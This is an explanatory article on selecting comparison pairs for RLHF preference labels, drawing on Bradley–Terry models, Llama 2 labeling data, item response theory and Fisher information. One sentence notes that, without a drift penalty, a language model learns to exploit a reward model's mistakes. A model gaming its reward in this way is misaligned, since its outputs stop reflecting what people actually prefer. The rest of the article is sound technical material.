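# Choosing comparison pairs so human preference labels stay informative as models improve

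## Why preference labels say less as models improve

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' responses. A developer shows a person, called the labeler, two responses, usually to the same prompt, and the labeler says which is better. The two responses are a comparison pair, and the recorded choice is a preference label. Developers collect comparisons because it is easier to compare responses than to write one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct response that someone could write for a model to copy.

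The running example comes from a public dataset of feedback on several models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that its information may be out of date. The labeler prefers the second answer, a choice anyone could make by checking the news. Choosing becomes difficult when both models get the name right.

### From labels to a trained model

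The usual route from labels to a better language model goes through a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers often build one by taking a pretrained language model, removing its output layer and fitting a layer that produces a single number. They then need an assumption that links scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Write Δ for the reward gap, the difference in value between the first response and the second by the standard the labeler should apply. The probability p that the labeler chooses the first response is

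p = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

where σ is the logistic function. At a gap of 0 the formula gives p = 0.5. At a gap of 1 it gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or 0.73, and at a gap of 3 it gives 1/(1 + 0.050), or 0.95. So out of a hundred labels on pairs with a gap of 3, about 95 go to the better response. With a gap of 1 about 73 do, and with a gap of 0 the labelers might as well toss coins. Only the difference matters: add ten points to every score and the probabilities stay where they were. The labels therefore cannot show whether both responses are good or both are poor.

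The developer trains the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This means minimising −log σ(Δ̂) over all the labels, where Δ̂ is the estimated gap in favour of the response the labeler chose. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the response's features, with weights w. The estimated gap is then w·z, where z is the difference between the two responses' features, and the training is a logistic regression. Once the scores are good enough, the developer trains the language model to write responses that score highly, subtracting a penalty, with strength τ, for drifting from the original model. Without the penalty, the language model tends to learn responses that score highly because of the reward model's mistakes.

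Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It relies on a property of the penalised objective just described. The best language model for a given reward satisfies

reward = τ log(π/π₀) + a term that depends only on the prompt,

where π is the probability that the trained model gives to a response and π₀ is the probability under the starting model. The extra term is the same for both responses and cancels when one subtracts them, which leaves a gap made up entirely of the language model's own probabilities. DPO puts that gap into the same loss and adjusts the language model directly. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the implied gap goes from 0 to τ log 4, or about 1.4τ.

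Either way, training depends on the same labels and the same formula, so DPO has the same problem with uninformative labels. Suppose a hundred labelers split evenly over a pair. Fifty labels push the estimated gap up, fifty push it down, and it settles at zero, which is correct. But most pairs get only one label or a handful. A single label on an evenly matched pair pushes the estimate in a random direction, and only other labels on similar pairs can average that out.

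Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, estimates that detecting a preference nine times out of ten takes roughly 2.63/(p − ½)² judgements, where p is the win rate. That is about 49 judgements at a gap of 1, and 731 at a gap of 0.24, which corresponds to a win rate of 56%. For a small gap Δ, p − ½ is close to Δ/4, so halving the gap quadruples the number of judgements. Lee studies votes between two models across many prompts, and the figures are a best case because Lee discards ties. They apply only to finding out which side is better. Fisher information, which measures how much one label sharpens an estimate on average, can rank pairs differently.

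### Meta's labels for Llama 2

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes in unusual detail how Meta collected preference labels while its model improved. Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches for Llama 2, a family of open-weight models it released in 2023. Labelers wrote a prompt, saw responses from two variants of the model and picked the one they preferred. They then rated how much better it was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta used the labels to train reward models and used those to train better versions of the chat model, which generated the responses for later batches.

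Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, and held back 1,000 examples from each batch to test them. The table shows the share of test pairs on which the reward model agreed with the labeler's choice.

| Labeler's rating | Safety reward model on safety pairs | Helpfulness reward model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
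| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| Average | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Guessing would score 50%, so on the bottom step the reward models had learned almost nothing that predicted the labeler's choice. Part of the shortfall comes from the labels themselves. If labelers choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, even a reward model that estimated every gap exactly would agree with only 73% of labels at a gap of 1. By the same formula, it would score 94.3% at a gap of 2.8 and 55.3% at a gap of 0.2. Meta's reward models were not perfect, so the real gaps were probably wider than that.

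Meta also built the ratings into the loss, requiring a wider score difference for a "significantly better" pair than for a "slightly better" one. With the larger of two margin settings, accuracy on the helpfulness test rose from 79.1% to 80.7% for pairs with the strongest preference rating, but fell from 54.5% to 54.3% for pairs with the weakest.

Touvron and colleagues report in an appendix that the share of pairs given the lowest rating, "negligibly better or unsure", rose "dramatically" from batch to batch, while strong preferences fell. They show this in a plot but give no percentages. They attribute the change to improvements in the chat model, which left labelers choosing between two equally good responses.

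That is probably part of the reason, but other things changed over the same weeks. Meta had asked labelers to start with simple prompts and move towards complex ones, and it also brought in new labelers. The average response grew from 159 tokens (word fragments) in the first batch to 259 in the last, and the average example, which includes the earlier conversation, grew from 547 tokens to 1,008. Long answers to hard questions are harder to compare, even when one is much better than the other. The appendix is therefore good evidence that labels weakened as Llama 2 improved, but weak evidence for any particular cause.

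### Repeated judgements, ties and changing labelers

Weak preferences also seem less stable when the same person judges the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, one response written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called it "much better" (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (58.6%). The researchers thought the slight preferences were too unstable to use, so they kept only the 291 pairs with strong preferences for their experiments.

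The difference is in the same direction as in Meta's accuracies, but the sample is tiny. If strong and slight preferences were equally stable, a difference this large would turn up by chance about one time in six. A quarter of the "much better" choices did not last three days, which may be more surprising. The researchers had screened each person's pairs and kept those that differed most in substance, so the responses were not nearly identical.

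Ties give a much larger sample, mostly from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". If closeness between models produces ties, versions of one model should tie more often than unrelated models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that 44% of votes between versions of one model were ties, against 35% between unrelated models (these figures seem to include "both are bad" votes). Lee likewise found ties concentrated among closely matched models.

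Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, dispute that reading. In 106,000 votes, they found that the distance between two models' ratings was almost unrelated to whether a vote ended in a draw. Draws were instead 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, according to GPT-4.1's ratings of a sample of 3,000. This finding conflicts with the reading less than it seems to, because a reward gap is a difference between two responses, not between the models that wrote them. On an easy question, a strong model and a weak one give the same answer, so the pair is close even if the models are far apart on a leaderboard. If that is right, progress makes close pairs more common even between unequal models, since more questions become easy for both.

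Smaller studies that looked at individual pairs suggest that a tie usually reflects closeness. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), two labelers compared proofs written by AI models. When the proofs were similar on some dimension, both labelers tended to record a tie on it independently. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five labelers judged the same 120 pairs. In 63% of the pairs they judged differently, one labeler recorded a tie and another made a clear choice. When two labelers both picked a side, they mostly picked the same one. Much of what looks like labelers contradicting each other is disagreement about whether one option is better at all.

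However, Bakshi and colleagues found that, among votes that picked a winner, related models were easier to separate than their scores implied. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while both models' results against other opponents implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues attribute this to near-copies sharing most of their content, so that voters compare them on the few details that differ. Many training pairs are even more closely related because both samples come from a single model, and for those the Bradley–Terry model may make labels look weaker than they are. Bakshi and colleagues offer this extension to reward models only as a hypothesis.

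Labelers change over time too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tracked 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. For the same pair, the share of votes that picked a winner fell by 1.62 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat and the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 points a month. Individual voters grew harsher, and later newcomers were harsher from their first vote than earlier ones. Yet in 2024, voters who did pick a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start. Anyone who tracks the share of clear choices across model generations is therefore measuring both the models and voters' rising expectations. The steady ranking is also evidence that these voters were not losing the ability to compare. At least for everyday chat up to mid-2024, labels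 probably weakened because of the pairs.

Published agreement figures can also overstate how much labelers agree if they are calculated after disagreements have been filtered out. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset of more than 40,000 pairs, with degree-holding specialists labeling science questions and working programmers labeling code. Its agreement score is 0.89, where 1 is perfect. But before calculating that score, Nvidia collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded any pair on which even those three were far apart. Meta used no such filter when it compared Llama 2 with rival models, and reported agreement between 0.37 and 0.55 on a different scale, with the lower values where the two models were evenly matched.

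### Close pairs and hidden differences

Two quite different situations produce labels that look like coin tosses. To see them apart, add one quantity to the formula:

p = σ(βΔ).

β is the labeler's sensitivity, or how strongly the choice responds to the reward gap. The plain Bradley–Terry model sets it to 1. If a labeler has β = 1 and the gap is 0.2, p is 0.55. If the gap is much larger, at 4, but the labeler can barely detect it, with β = 0.05, p is also 0.55. The choices depend only on the product of β and the gap, which is 0.2 in both cases, so labels from such labelers on that one pair can't distinguish the two cases, no matter how many are collected.

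A pair with a small Δ is a close pair. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) encountered the difficulty of labeling close pairs when they piloted a study of everyday dialogue for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*. Labelers could judge whether a reply was a reasonable next thing to say but struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another, so the researchers replaced the comparison with a yes-or-no question. In the main study, replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 scored about equally well on reasonableness. Agreement between labelers did not fall with the newer models, but these were ratings rather than preferences, so they give little evidence of how hard it would be to choose between two replies from GPT-5.

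A pair has a hidden difference when the gap in quality is large but the labeler cannot detect it with the time and knowledge available. Researchers can suspect one when they create the gap themselves. *JudgmentBench* (2026) prepared answers to legal tasks at several intended levels of quality, and labelers preferred the answer designed to be better 66.9% of the time. Some of the remaining third may be close pairs, since an answer designed to be worse need not be much worse. In the rest, the labelers would have missed a real difference.

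A wrong label does little harm when the two responses are nearly equal in quality, and a developer who wants more from the labeling budget can look for other pairs. If the labeler misses a real difference in quality, the harm grows with the size of that difference, and more labels of the same kind would not help. The labeler needs more time, more expertise or some kind of tool.

Computers can check some mathematical proofs that are too long for people to judge. Lean is a language for writing proofs in which a computer checks every step. If a model wrote a ten-million-line proof in Lean, a person reading one line per second without stopping would need about 116 days to finish it. A labeler asked to choose between that proof and a copy with one broken step would be guessing, but a computer running Lean's checker could identify the valid one.

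Most tasks people give language models have no such checker. Wang and colleagues give the example of writing an engaging story. Rules can score an answer in mathematics or competitive programming, but a reader still has to judge a story's pace and plot.

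## How adaptive testing matches questions to ability

A question that every student or no student answers correctly does not help an examiner separate strong students from weak ones. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, use item response theory to decide which questions are worth asking. It uses the same logistic function that links reward gaps to preference labels. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) traces the theory's foundations to work by Georg Rasch, Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick in the 1960s. Exams such as the GRE have used the theory to choose each candidate's questions during the test.

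### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The theory places people and questions on one scale. Write θ for the ability of the examinee, the person taking the test, and b for the difficulty of a question. In the one-parameter model, the probability P of a correct answer is

P = σ(θ − b).

An examinee whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if the examinee's ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below.

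The two-parameter model lets some questions separate examinees more sharply than others:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here a is the question's discrimination. If a is 2, an examinee whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty answers correctly 88% of the time, and one a unit below does so 12% of the time. If a is 0.5, those figures are 62% and 38%, so a single answer is much weaker evidence of which examinee gave it. Discrimination plays the same role in this formula as the labeler's sensitivity β does in p = σ(βΔ).

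Multiple-choice questions need a third parameter, because an examinee who knows nothing can still guess correctly. The three-parameter model, which Allan Birnbaum introduced in 1968, is

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)),

where c is the success rate of someone with very little ability. With four options one might expect c to be 0.25. Estimates usually come out slightly lower, according to van der Linden, in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, because examinees who guess do not simply pick an option at random.

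### The information in one answer

Fisher information measures how much one answer should sharpen the estimate of θ. Let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log-probability of the answer is y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P), and its slope with respect to θ is

(y − P)P′ / (P(1 − P)),

where P′ is the rate at which P rises with ability. This slope is the push that the answer gives to the ability estimate, upwards if the answer is correct and downwards if it is wrong. At the true ability the pushes average out to zero. Fisher information is the average of their squares, and since the average of (y − P)² is P(1 − P), it equals

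P′² / (P(1 − P)).

In the two-parameter model, P′ is aP(1 − P), so the information is a²P(1 − P). The one-parameter model is the case where a is 1.

The information from separate answers adds up if the answers are independent once ability is fixed. Several labelers who all make the same mistake on a pair would break that assumption. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the variance of the ability estimate approaches one divided by the total information as the test gets longer. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's error, is the square root of the variance. The table applies this to questions with a discrimination of 1.

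| Ability minus difficulty | P | P(1 − P) | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 45 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 57 |
| 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 124 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 1,123 |

A question gives the same information whether the test-taker has a 10% or a 90% chance of answering correctly, so one that is much too hard is as wasteful as one that is much too easy. Small mismatches lose little information. At a 73% chance, a question still gives 79% of the maximum. Discrimination matters more. Doubling it quadruples the information from a well-matched question, so 12 such questions would replace 45 with the original discrimination.

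Information peaks at 50% because of the shape of the logistic curve. Answers are most random when the chance of being right is even, and this randomness reduces information, which is why P(1 − P) appears in the denominator of the general formula. But the logistic curve is also steepest at 50%, which more than offsets the randomness. If P instead rose in a straight line from 0 to 1, P′ would be constant and information would be lowest at 50%. This argument for evenly matched pairs therefore depends on the Bradley–Terry model, or at least on a curve with a similar shape.

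### The adaptive loop

A conventional test gives everyone the same questions, often of average difficulty. Such a test measures average examinees precisely but is much less precise for those far from the average (Weiss, 2011, *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing*). Lord (1968), in *Some Test Theory for Tailored Testing*, called the alternative a tailored test, in which the examinee's answers so far determine the next question.

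Suppose a computer has a bank of questions at every difficulty, all with a discrimination of 1. Its only information about the examinee is that abilities in the population have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its first estimate is 0. It selects the question that is most informative at that ability, one with a difficulty of 0. The examinee answers correctly. The computer updates its estimate to the ability that is now most probable, 0.40, and selects a question of that difficulty. The examinee gets it wrong, and the estimate drops to 0.07. A correct answer to a question of difficulty 0.07 then raises the estimate to 0.35.

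After these three questions the standard error has fallen from 1 to 0.76. The computer keeps estimating, selecting and updating until the standard error reaches a target or the examinee has answered a set number of questions. Each question can add at most 0.25 to the information, so reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 41 questions. That is slightly fewer than in the table because knowing the spread of abilities in the population provides as much information as four questions.

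Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ran this loop on 38 language models. Their bank held 2,815 multiple-choice medical questions, and they estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of more than 40,000 medical students. Each test stopped when the standard error of the ability estimate reached 0.3. The models answered 1.3% of the bank, or about 37 questions, which is close to the 41 in the example. The resulting ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with estimates from the whole bank.

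Both sets of estimates come from the same question bank and formula, so the correlation is evidence that a short test can replace a long one, but it doesn't show what the long one measures. Zheng and colleagues also used the two-parameter model, which assumes that nobody guesses. Van der Linden criticises that choice where guessing is clearly possible, and recommends setting the guessing parameter, c, somewhat above zero even if it is hard to estimate.

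### Two ways to apply the theory to comparisons

To apply adaptive testing to preference labels, we have to decide what counts as the examinee and what counts as the question. There are two sensible choices, and they lead to different comparison pairs.

Suppose first that a response is the examinee and its opponent is the question. "Answering correctly" then means winning the comparison. The value of the first response replaces θ, the value of the opponent replaces b, and the difference between them is the reward gap Δ. The one-parameter model has become the Bradley–Terry model. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a university course, uses this correspondence to carry the factor p(1 − p) over from test questions to pairs. With the labeler's sensitivity included, one label has information

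β²p(1 − p)

about the gap. This is highest at p = 0.5, so the best opponent is one that is exactly as good as the response.

This result applies to estimating how good a response is when its opponent's value is already known. It is consistent with Lee's estimate that finding the better response takes far more judgements when the gap is small. Labels on close pairs measure the gap slightly more precisely, but a small gap must be measured far more precisely to tell which response is better. With β = 1, labelers need to judge an even pair 45 times to bring the standard error of the gap down to 0.3, against 57 times for a pair with a gap of 1. But an estimated gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.3 leaves little doubt about which response is better, while an estimate of 0.24 with nearly the same error leaves plenty.

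Now suppose that the labeler is the examinee and the pair is the question. A correct answer means choosing the better response, θ is the labeler's skill, and b is high when the gap is small or hard to see. A labeler who has no idea will still choose correctly half the time, so c is 0.5. Writing s for σ(a(θ − b)), the three-parameter model gives

P = (1 + s)/2.

The slope P′ is as(1 − s)/2, and P(1 − P) is (1 + s)(1 − s)/4. Putting these into the general formula gives information of

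a²s²(1 − s)/(1 + s).

Setting the derivative to zero leaves s² + s = 1, which gives s = 0.618 and P = 0.809. So the best pair for measuring a labeler's skill is one that the labeler gets right about 81% of the time.

Birnbaum's formula gives the best match for any level of guessing:

θ − b = (1/a) log[(1 + √(1 + 8c))/2].

With c = 0, the right-hand side is zero, which gives the 50% rule again. With c = 0.25, as for a four-option question, the best success rate is 68%. If c for a two-way choice were 0.45, slightly below random guessing as van der Linden's observation suggests, the best rate would be 79%. Magis (2013), in *A note on the item information function of the four-parameter logistic model*, starts from Lord's 1980 derivation for the three-parameter model and considers a fourth parameter, which allows the success rate to level off below 100% even among the most able examinees.

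The table compares the two results, with β and a set to 1. Each column concerns a different unknown, so only figures in the same column can be compared.

| Chance of choosing the better response | Information about the reward gap | Information about the labeler's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.240 | 0.027 |
| 75% | 0.188 | 0.083 |
| 81% | 0.154 | 0.090 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.071 |
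| 99% | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The difference is greatest at 50%. An even split between labelers is good evidence that the gap is near zero, but a pair on which the labeler is purely guessing is useless for measuring skill, because the answer depends only on luck. Guessing also makes a test of skill almost three times as long, because the maximum in the last column is 0.090, compared with 0.25 for a question that nobody can guess.

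The 81% figure assumes that skill and difficulty are positions on the same scale. In p = σ(βΔ), skill is instead the multiplier β. The information about β is Δ²p(1 − p), which peaks where βΔ is about 2.4 and the labeler is right 92% of the time. Under either model, a developer screening labelers should use pairs that have known correct answers and that good candidates usually get right.

The first version is more relevant to training a reward model, because the unknown is the value of the responses. An exam board knows how difficult its questions are from earlier examinees, but a developer with two newly generated responses has no such record and must start from provisional estimates, usually from a reward model trained on earlier labels. A reward model also has many weights to estimate, so it matters how the two responses differ as well as how evenly matched they are.

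A pair with p near 0.5 can still be uninformative. Two pairs in the previous section both had p = 0.55, but β was 1 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Since the information about the gap is proportional to β², one label on the first pair gives as much information as 400 labels on the second. If we chose pairs only by how close p is to 0.5, we would rate these two as equally good.

In ordinary testing, matching question difficulty to ability while ignoring discrimination can achieve less than half of the possible saving in test length. Eggen and Verschoor (2004), in *Optimal Testing With Easy or Difficult Items in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated 4,000 examinees and a bank of 300 questions with varying discriminations. Matching the precision of 30 random questions took 10 questions when they were selected by information, but 22 when they were selected for having the difficulty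 closest to the estimated ability.

### Poor early estimates and overused questions

A question that gives the most information at the estimated ability may give little at the true one. This matters most early in a test, when the estimate rests on only a few answers. For example, if two questions have a difficulty of 0 and discriminations of 2 and 1, their information at an estimated ability of 0 is 1 and 0.25, so the computer picks the first. But if the examinee's true ability is 2, the first question gives less information than the second (0.07 versus 0.10), because this examinee will almost certainly answer the first correctly.

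Zhuang and colleagues describe a remedy that Hua-Hua Chang and Zhiliang Ying proposed in 1996. It scores a question by how well the answer would separate the current ability estimate from other abilities in a window around it. The measure of separation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities at two abilities. After t answers, the window extends 3/√t on each side of the estimate, which is 3 units after one answer and 1 unit after nine. The computer therefore no longer treats an early estimate as exact. It would still pick the sharper of the two questions above, though, because that question better separates an ability of 0 from an ability of 2.

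In 1999 Chang and Ying proposed saving the most discriminating questions for later in the test. The computer starts with questions of low discrimination, which are useful over a wide range of abilities, and moves to highly discriminating ones once it has a better estimate of the candidate's ability. This also uses the question bank more evenly. Otherwise, adaptive tests often use some questions very frequently and others hardly ever, as Eggen (2001) notes in *Overexposure And Underexposure Of Items In Computerized Adaptive Testing*. Frequent reuse is a security problem in exams because candidates can tell each other which questions to expect.

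Exam boards limit how often a question can appear, since overused questions are more likely to leak. In Eggen and Verschoor's simulations, limiting each question to 30% of tests raised the number of questions needed from 10 to 12, a seemingly modest increase. Leaks matter less when the questions are comparison pairs, but relying too heavily on one kind of pair could still do harm. For example, if labelers respond more strongly to quality differences in coding than in fiction, a rule that maximises information about the quality gap will tend to choose coding pairs, and the reward model may learn little about fiction.

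A developer can also avoid some of these problems by choosing all the questions before seeing any answers. Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026) suggest in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* that these fixed designs may be more robust than adaptive ones when the underlying model is wrong. Fixed designs typically need more questions, however, because they cannot adjust to the person answering.

### The cost of an easier test

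If an adaptive test works as intended, even the best examinees get about half the questions wrong. School tests are usually easier. Eggen and Verschoor put the average student's chance of success on a typical question at 60% or 70%. They were concerned that failing so often on an adaptive test could make examinees anxious and lower their scores. Bergstrom, Lunz and Gershon, using the one-parameter model, had already modified the algorithm in 1992 to select easier questions. Gershon also suggested making the first question, and perhaps every question, slightly easy, according to *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, a guide to the method.

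Eggen and Verschoor found a way to target a success rate when questions vary in discrimination. Their method picks the most informative question for someone slightly less able than the examinee. To aim for a success rate of P, it lowers the estimated ability by (1/a) log(P/(1 − P)) before searching the bank, which is 0.85/a for a target of 70%. They tested it on the bank of 300 questions and another of 3,000, and counted how many questions the test needed at each target to match the precision of 30 random ones. The prediction in the second column multiplies 11, the number needed at 50%, by 0.25/(P(1 − P)).

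| Target success rate | Predicted questions | Large bank: questions needed | Large bank: actual success rate | Small bank: questions needed | Small bank: actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 11 | 50.0% | 10 | 49.4% |
| 60% | 11.5 | 12 | 60.1% | 10 | 55.1% |
| 70% | 13.1 | 13 | 70.2% | 11 | 60.9% |
| 80% | 17.2 | 17 | 79.7% | 12 | 65.4% |
| 90% | 30.6 | 29 | 88.9% | 16 | 71.7% |

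Results from the large bank closely match the prediction. Raising the success rate to 70% takes about a fifth more questions, and raising it to 90% takes more than two and a half times as many.

In Eggen and Verschoor's simulations with the small bank, examinees got only 61% of answers right when the target was 70%, because the bank did not have enough easy questions. Getting them to 72% took 16 questions instead of 10. These results contradict Eggen and Verschoor's conclusion that the small bank can deliver 70% correct answers with one extra question. The easier tests seem to need few extra questions in the small bank mainly because they were harder than intended.

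It is less clear that examinees benefit. In *An Empirical Study of Computerized Adaptive Test Administration Conditions*, Lunz and Bergstrom randomly assigned students in medical technology programs to different versions of an adaptive test and used a paper test to adjust for differences in ability. They varied the target difficulty, the difficulty of the first question, the minimum length and how much control the students had over the test. They report that only control had a significant effect on performance. The experiment could have missed a small effect of difficulty, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

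Other studies let examinees choose the difficulty of each question. Eggen and Verschoor cite a 2001 meta-analysis by Pitkin and Vispoel, which found that such tests generally reduced anxiety and raised scores slightly. These tests needed more questions for the same precision, and bias in the ability estimates may account for part of the score gain.

Unlike examinees who keep failing, labelers who judge close pairs usually have nobody marking their choices, but they may still find these pairs slower or more tiring to judge. If an even pair took twice as long to judge as a pair with a gap of 1, the pair with the gap would give more information per hour, because it gives only 21% less information per label.

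## How much one comparison tells a reward model

Adaptive testing estimates one number at a time, such as an examinee's ability or the value of one response. Training a reward model estimates the weights w, which the model applies to every response, including those no labeler has seen. A label on one pair is therefore useful only if it improves predictions about other pairs. An even match is best for measuring the gap between two responses, but labeling it can do almost nothing to improve those predictions.

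### The information matrix

Suppose that a response's score is a weighted sum of its features and that the labeler's sensitivity is 1. The labeler then chooses the first response with probability p = σ(w·z), where z is the difference between the two responses' features. Let y be 1 if the labeler chooses the first response and 0 otherwise. By the same steps as for a single ability, the slope of the label's log-probability with respect to w is

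(y − p)z.

This slope has one entry per weight. It always points along z, so a label pushes the weights in the direction of the pair's feature difference and in no other direction. Fisher information is the average square of the slope, as it was for a single ability. With many weights, the "square" is a table of all the products of two entries, written zzᵀ. The average of (y − p)² is p(1 − p), so one label contributes p(1 − p)zzᵀ. If labels are independent given the weights, the contributions add up to the Fisher information matrix

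M = Σ p(1 − p)zzᵀ,

where the sum runs over the labeled pairs. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use this matrix to choose pairs for labeling. With many labels, its inverse M⁻¹ approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights. The inverse also gives the uncertainty about pairs that nobody has labeled. If a new pair has feature difference z₀, the variance of its predicted gap is z₀ᵀM⁻¹z₀.

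Each contribution has two factors. The first, p(1 − p), is largest when the outcome is most uncertain. The second, zzᵀ, grows with the square of the difference in features. A good pair needs both some uncertainty about the outcome and some difference in features, so Shen and colleagues favour varied pairs with moderate reward gaps.

Suppose the features are accuracy and clarity, and every labeled pair differs only in accuracy. Then every entry of M that involves clarity is zero, so M has no inverse. More labels of the same kind would never show how much labelers care about clarity.

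Real reward models have far more than two features. For older models, Liu and colleagues list 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Since one label informs a single direction, a model with 4,096 features needs at least 4,096 labels before M can have an inverse. Even then, labels on pairs that answer the same prompt give no information about features that depend only on the prompt, because those features cancel. Shen and colleagues therefore also consider pairs that answer different prompts.

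Using this formula involves two approximations. The matrix contains p, which depends on the weights the developer is trying to learn, so in practice the developer substitutes the current reward model's prediction. The formula also treats the features as fixed. Shen and colleagues apply it to the last layer of a neural network, but training usually changes the earlier layers too, which changes the features.

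### The best pair for one weight

With a single feature, the predicted gap is d = wz and one label's information about w is z²p(1 − p). Replacing z with d/w gives

d²σ(d)(1 − σ(d))/w².

The factor d² is larger for wide gaps, and the rest is larger for narrow ones. Setting the derivative of their product to zero gives d(2σ(d) − 1) = 2, so the product peaks near d = 2.4, where the better response wins about 92% of the time. The best gap for measuring a labeler's sensitivity was the same, because β multiplies the gap just as w multiplies the feature difference.

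The table's last column gives the number of labels needed to reduce the standard error of w to a tenth of w.

| Predicted gap d | Better response wins | p(1 − p) | d²p(1 − p) | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.059 | 1,702 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 | 509 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.420 | 238 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.439 | 228 |
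| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.407 | 246 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.283 | 354 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.089 | 1,126 |

A comparison gives the most information at a reward gap of 2.4, but any gap between 2 and 3 gives more than 92% of that maximum, so a developer doesn't need to hit 2.4 exactly. A gap of 0.5 gives less information than a gap of 6, even though the outcome at 6 is almost certain.

An even match came out best for a single gap because the gap itself was the unknown in that calculation, as if each response had a weight of its own. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, call this the tabular setting. In this setting, z has a 1 for the first response, a −1 for the second and a 0 for each of the others. Its length is the same for every pair, so only p(1 − p) is left to maximise. A label on one pair also gives no direct information about a response outside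 it.

The reward model uses the same weights for every pair, so an error in a weight changes the predicted gap more when the pair's features differ more. If w is wrong by 0.1, the predicted gap is wrong by 0.01 when the features differ by 0.1, and by 0.24 when they differ by 2.4. The larger error takes fewer labels to detect, at least until the outcome is so predictable that the labels hardly vary.

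### Several weights

When a reward model has only one weight, the outcome of a comparison is uncertain only if the feature difference is small, but with several weights, large differences can offset each other. For example, if accuracy and clarity both have a weight of 1, a labeler might be torn between a much more accurate response and a much clearer one.

The information a comparison gives about the weights along any unit vector v is p(1 − p)(v·z)². The table applies this formula to the balance between the two weights, v = (1, −1)/√2, and to their overall size, v = (1, 1)/√2.

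| Pair | Feature difference z | First response wins | Information about balance | Information about size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | (0.1, −0.1) | 50% | 0.005 | 0 |
| Large offsetting differences | (3, −3) | 50% | 4.5 | 0 |
| First response better on both | (1.2, 1.2) | 92% | 0 | 0.22 |

A label on the offsetting pair gives 900 times as much information about the balance as a label on the near-duplicates, even though p is the same for both.

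So the 92% result applies to the overall size of the weights, while even pairs with large differences are best for learning the trade-offs between features. Doubling every weight leaves the order of the responses unchanged, but during training it makes the reward count for more against the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two responses are both optimal but have nearly the same features, so a developer learns very little from comparing them. The developer would learn more from a comparison that includes a response with different features, even a worse one.

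### When both responses come from one improving model

Developers often draw both responses from the model they are training. Suppose training makes this model more consistent and halves the spread of its responses' features. Every z is then half as long, every predicted gap is half as large, and every p moves towards 0.5.

When a pair's gap falls from 1 to 0.5, p(1 − p) rises from 0.197 to 0.235, but the information about the weight falls from 0.197 to 0.059, or 30% of what it was. It falls to 25% for a pair whose gap drops from 0.2 to 0.1, and to exactly a quarter for an even pair with offsetting differences. The developer then needs about four times as many labels to learn the weights equally well. Judging the pairs by the uncertainty of their outcomes would wrongly suggest that they had become more informative.

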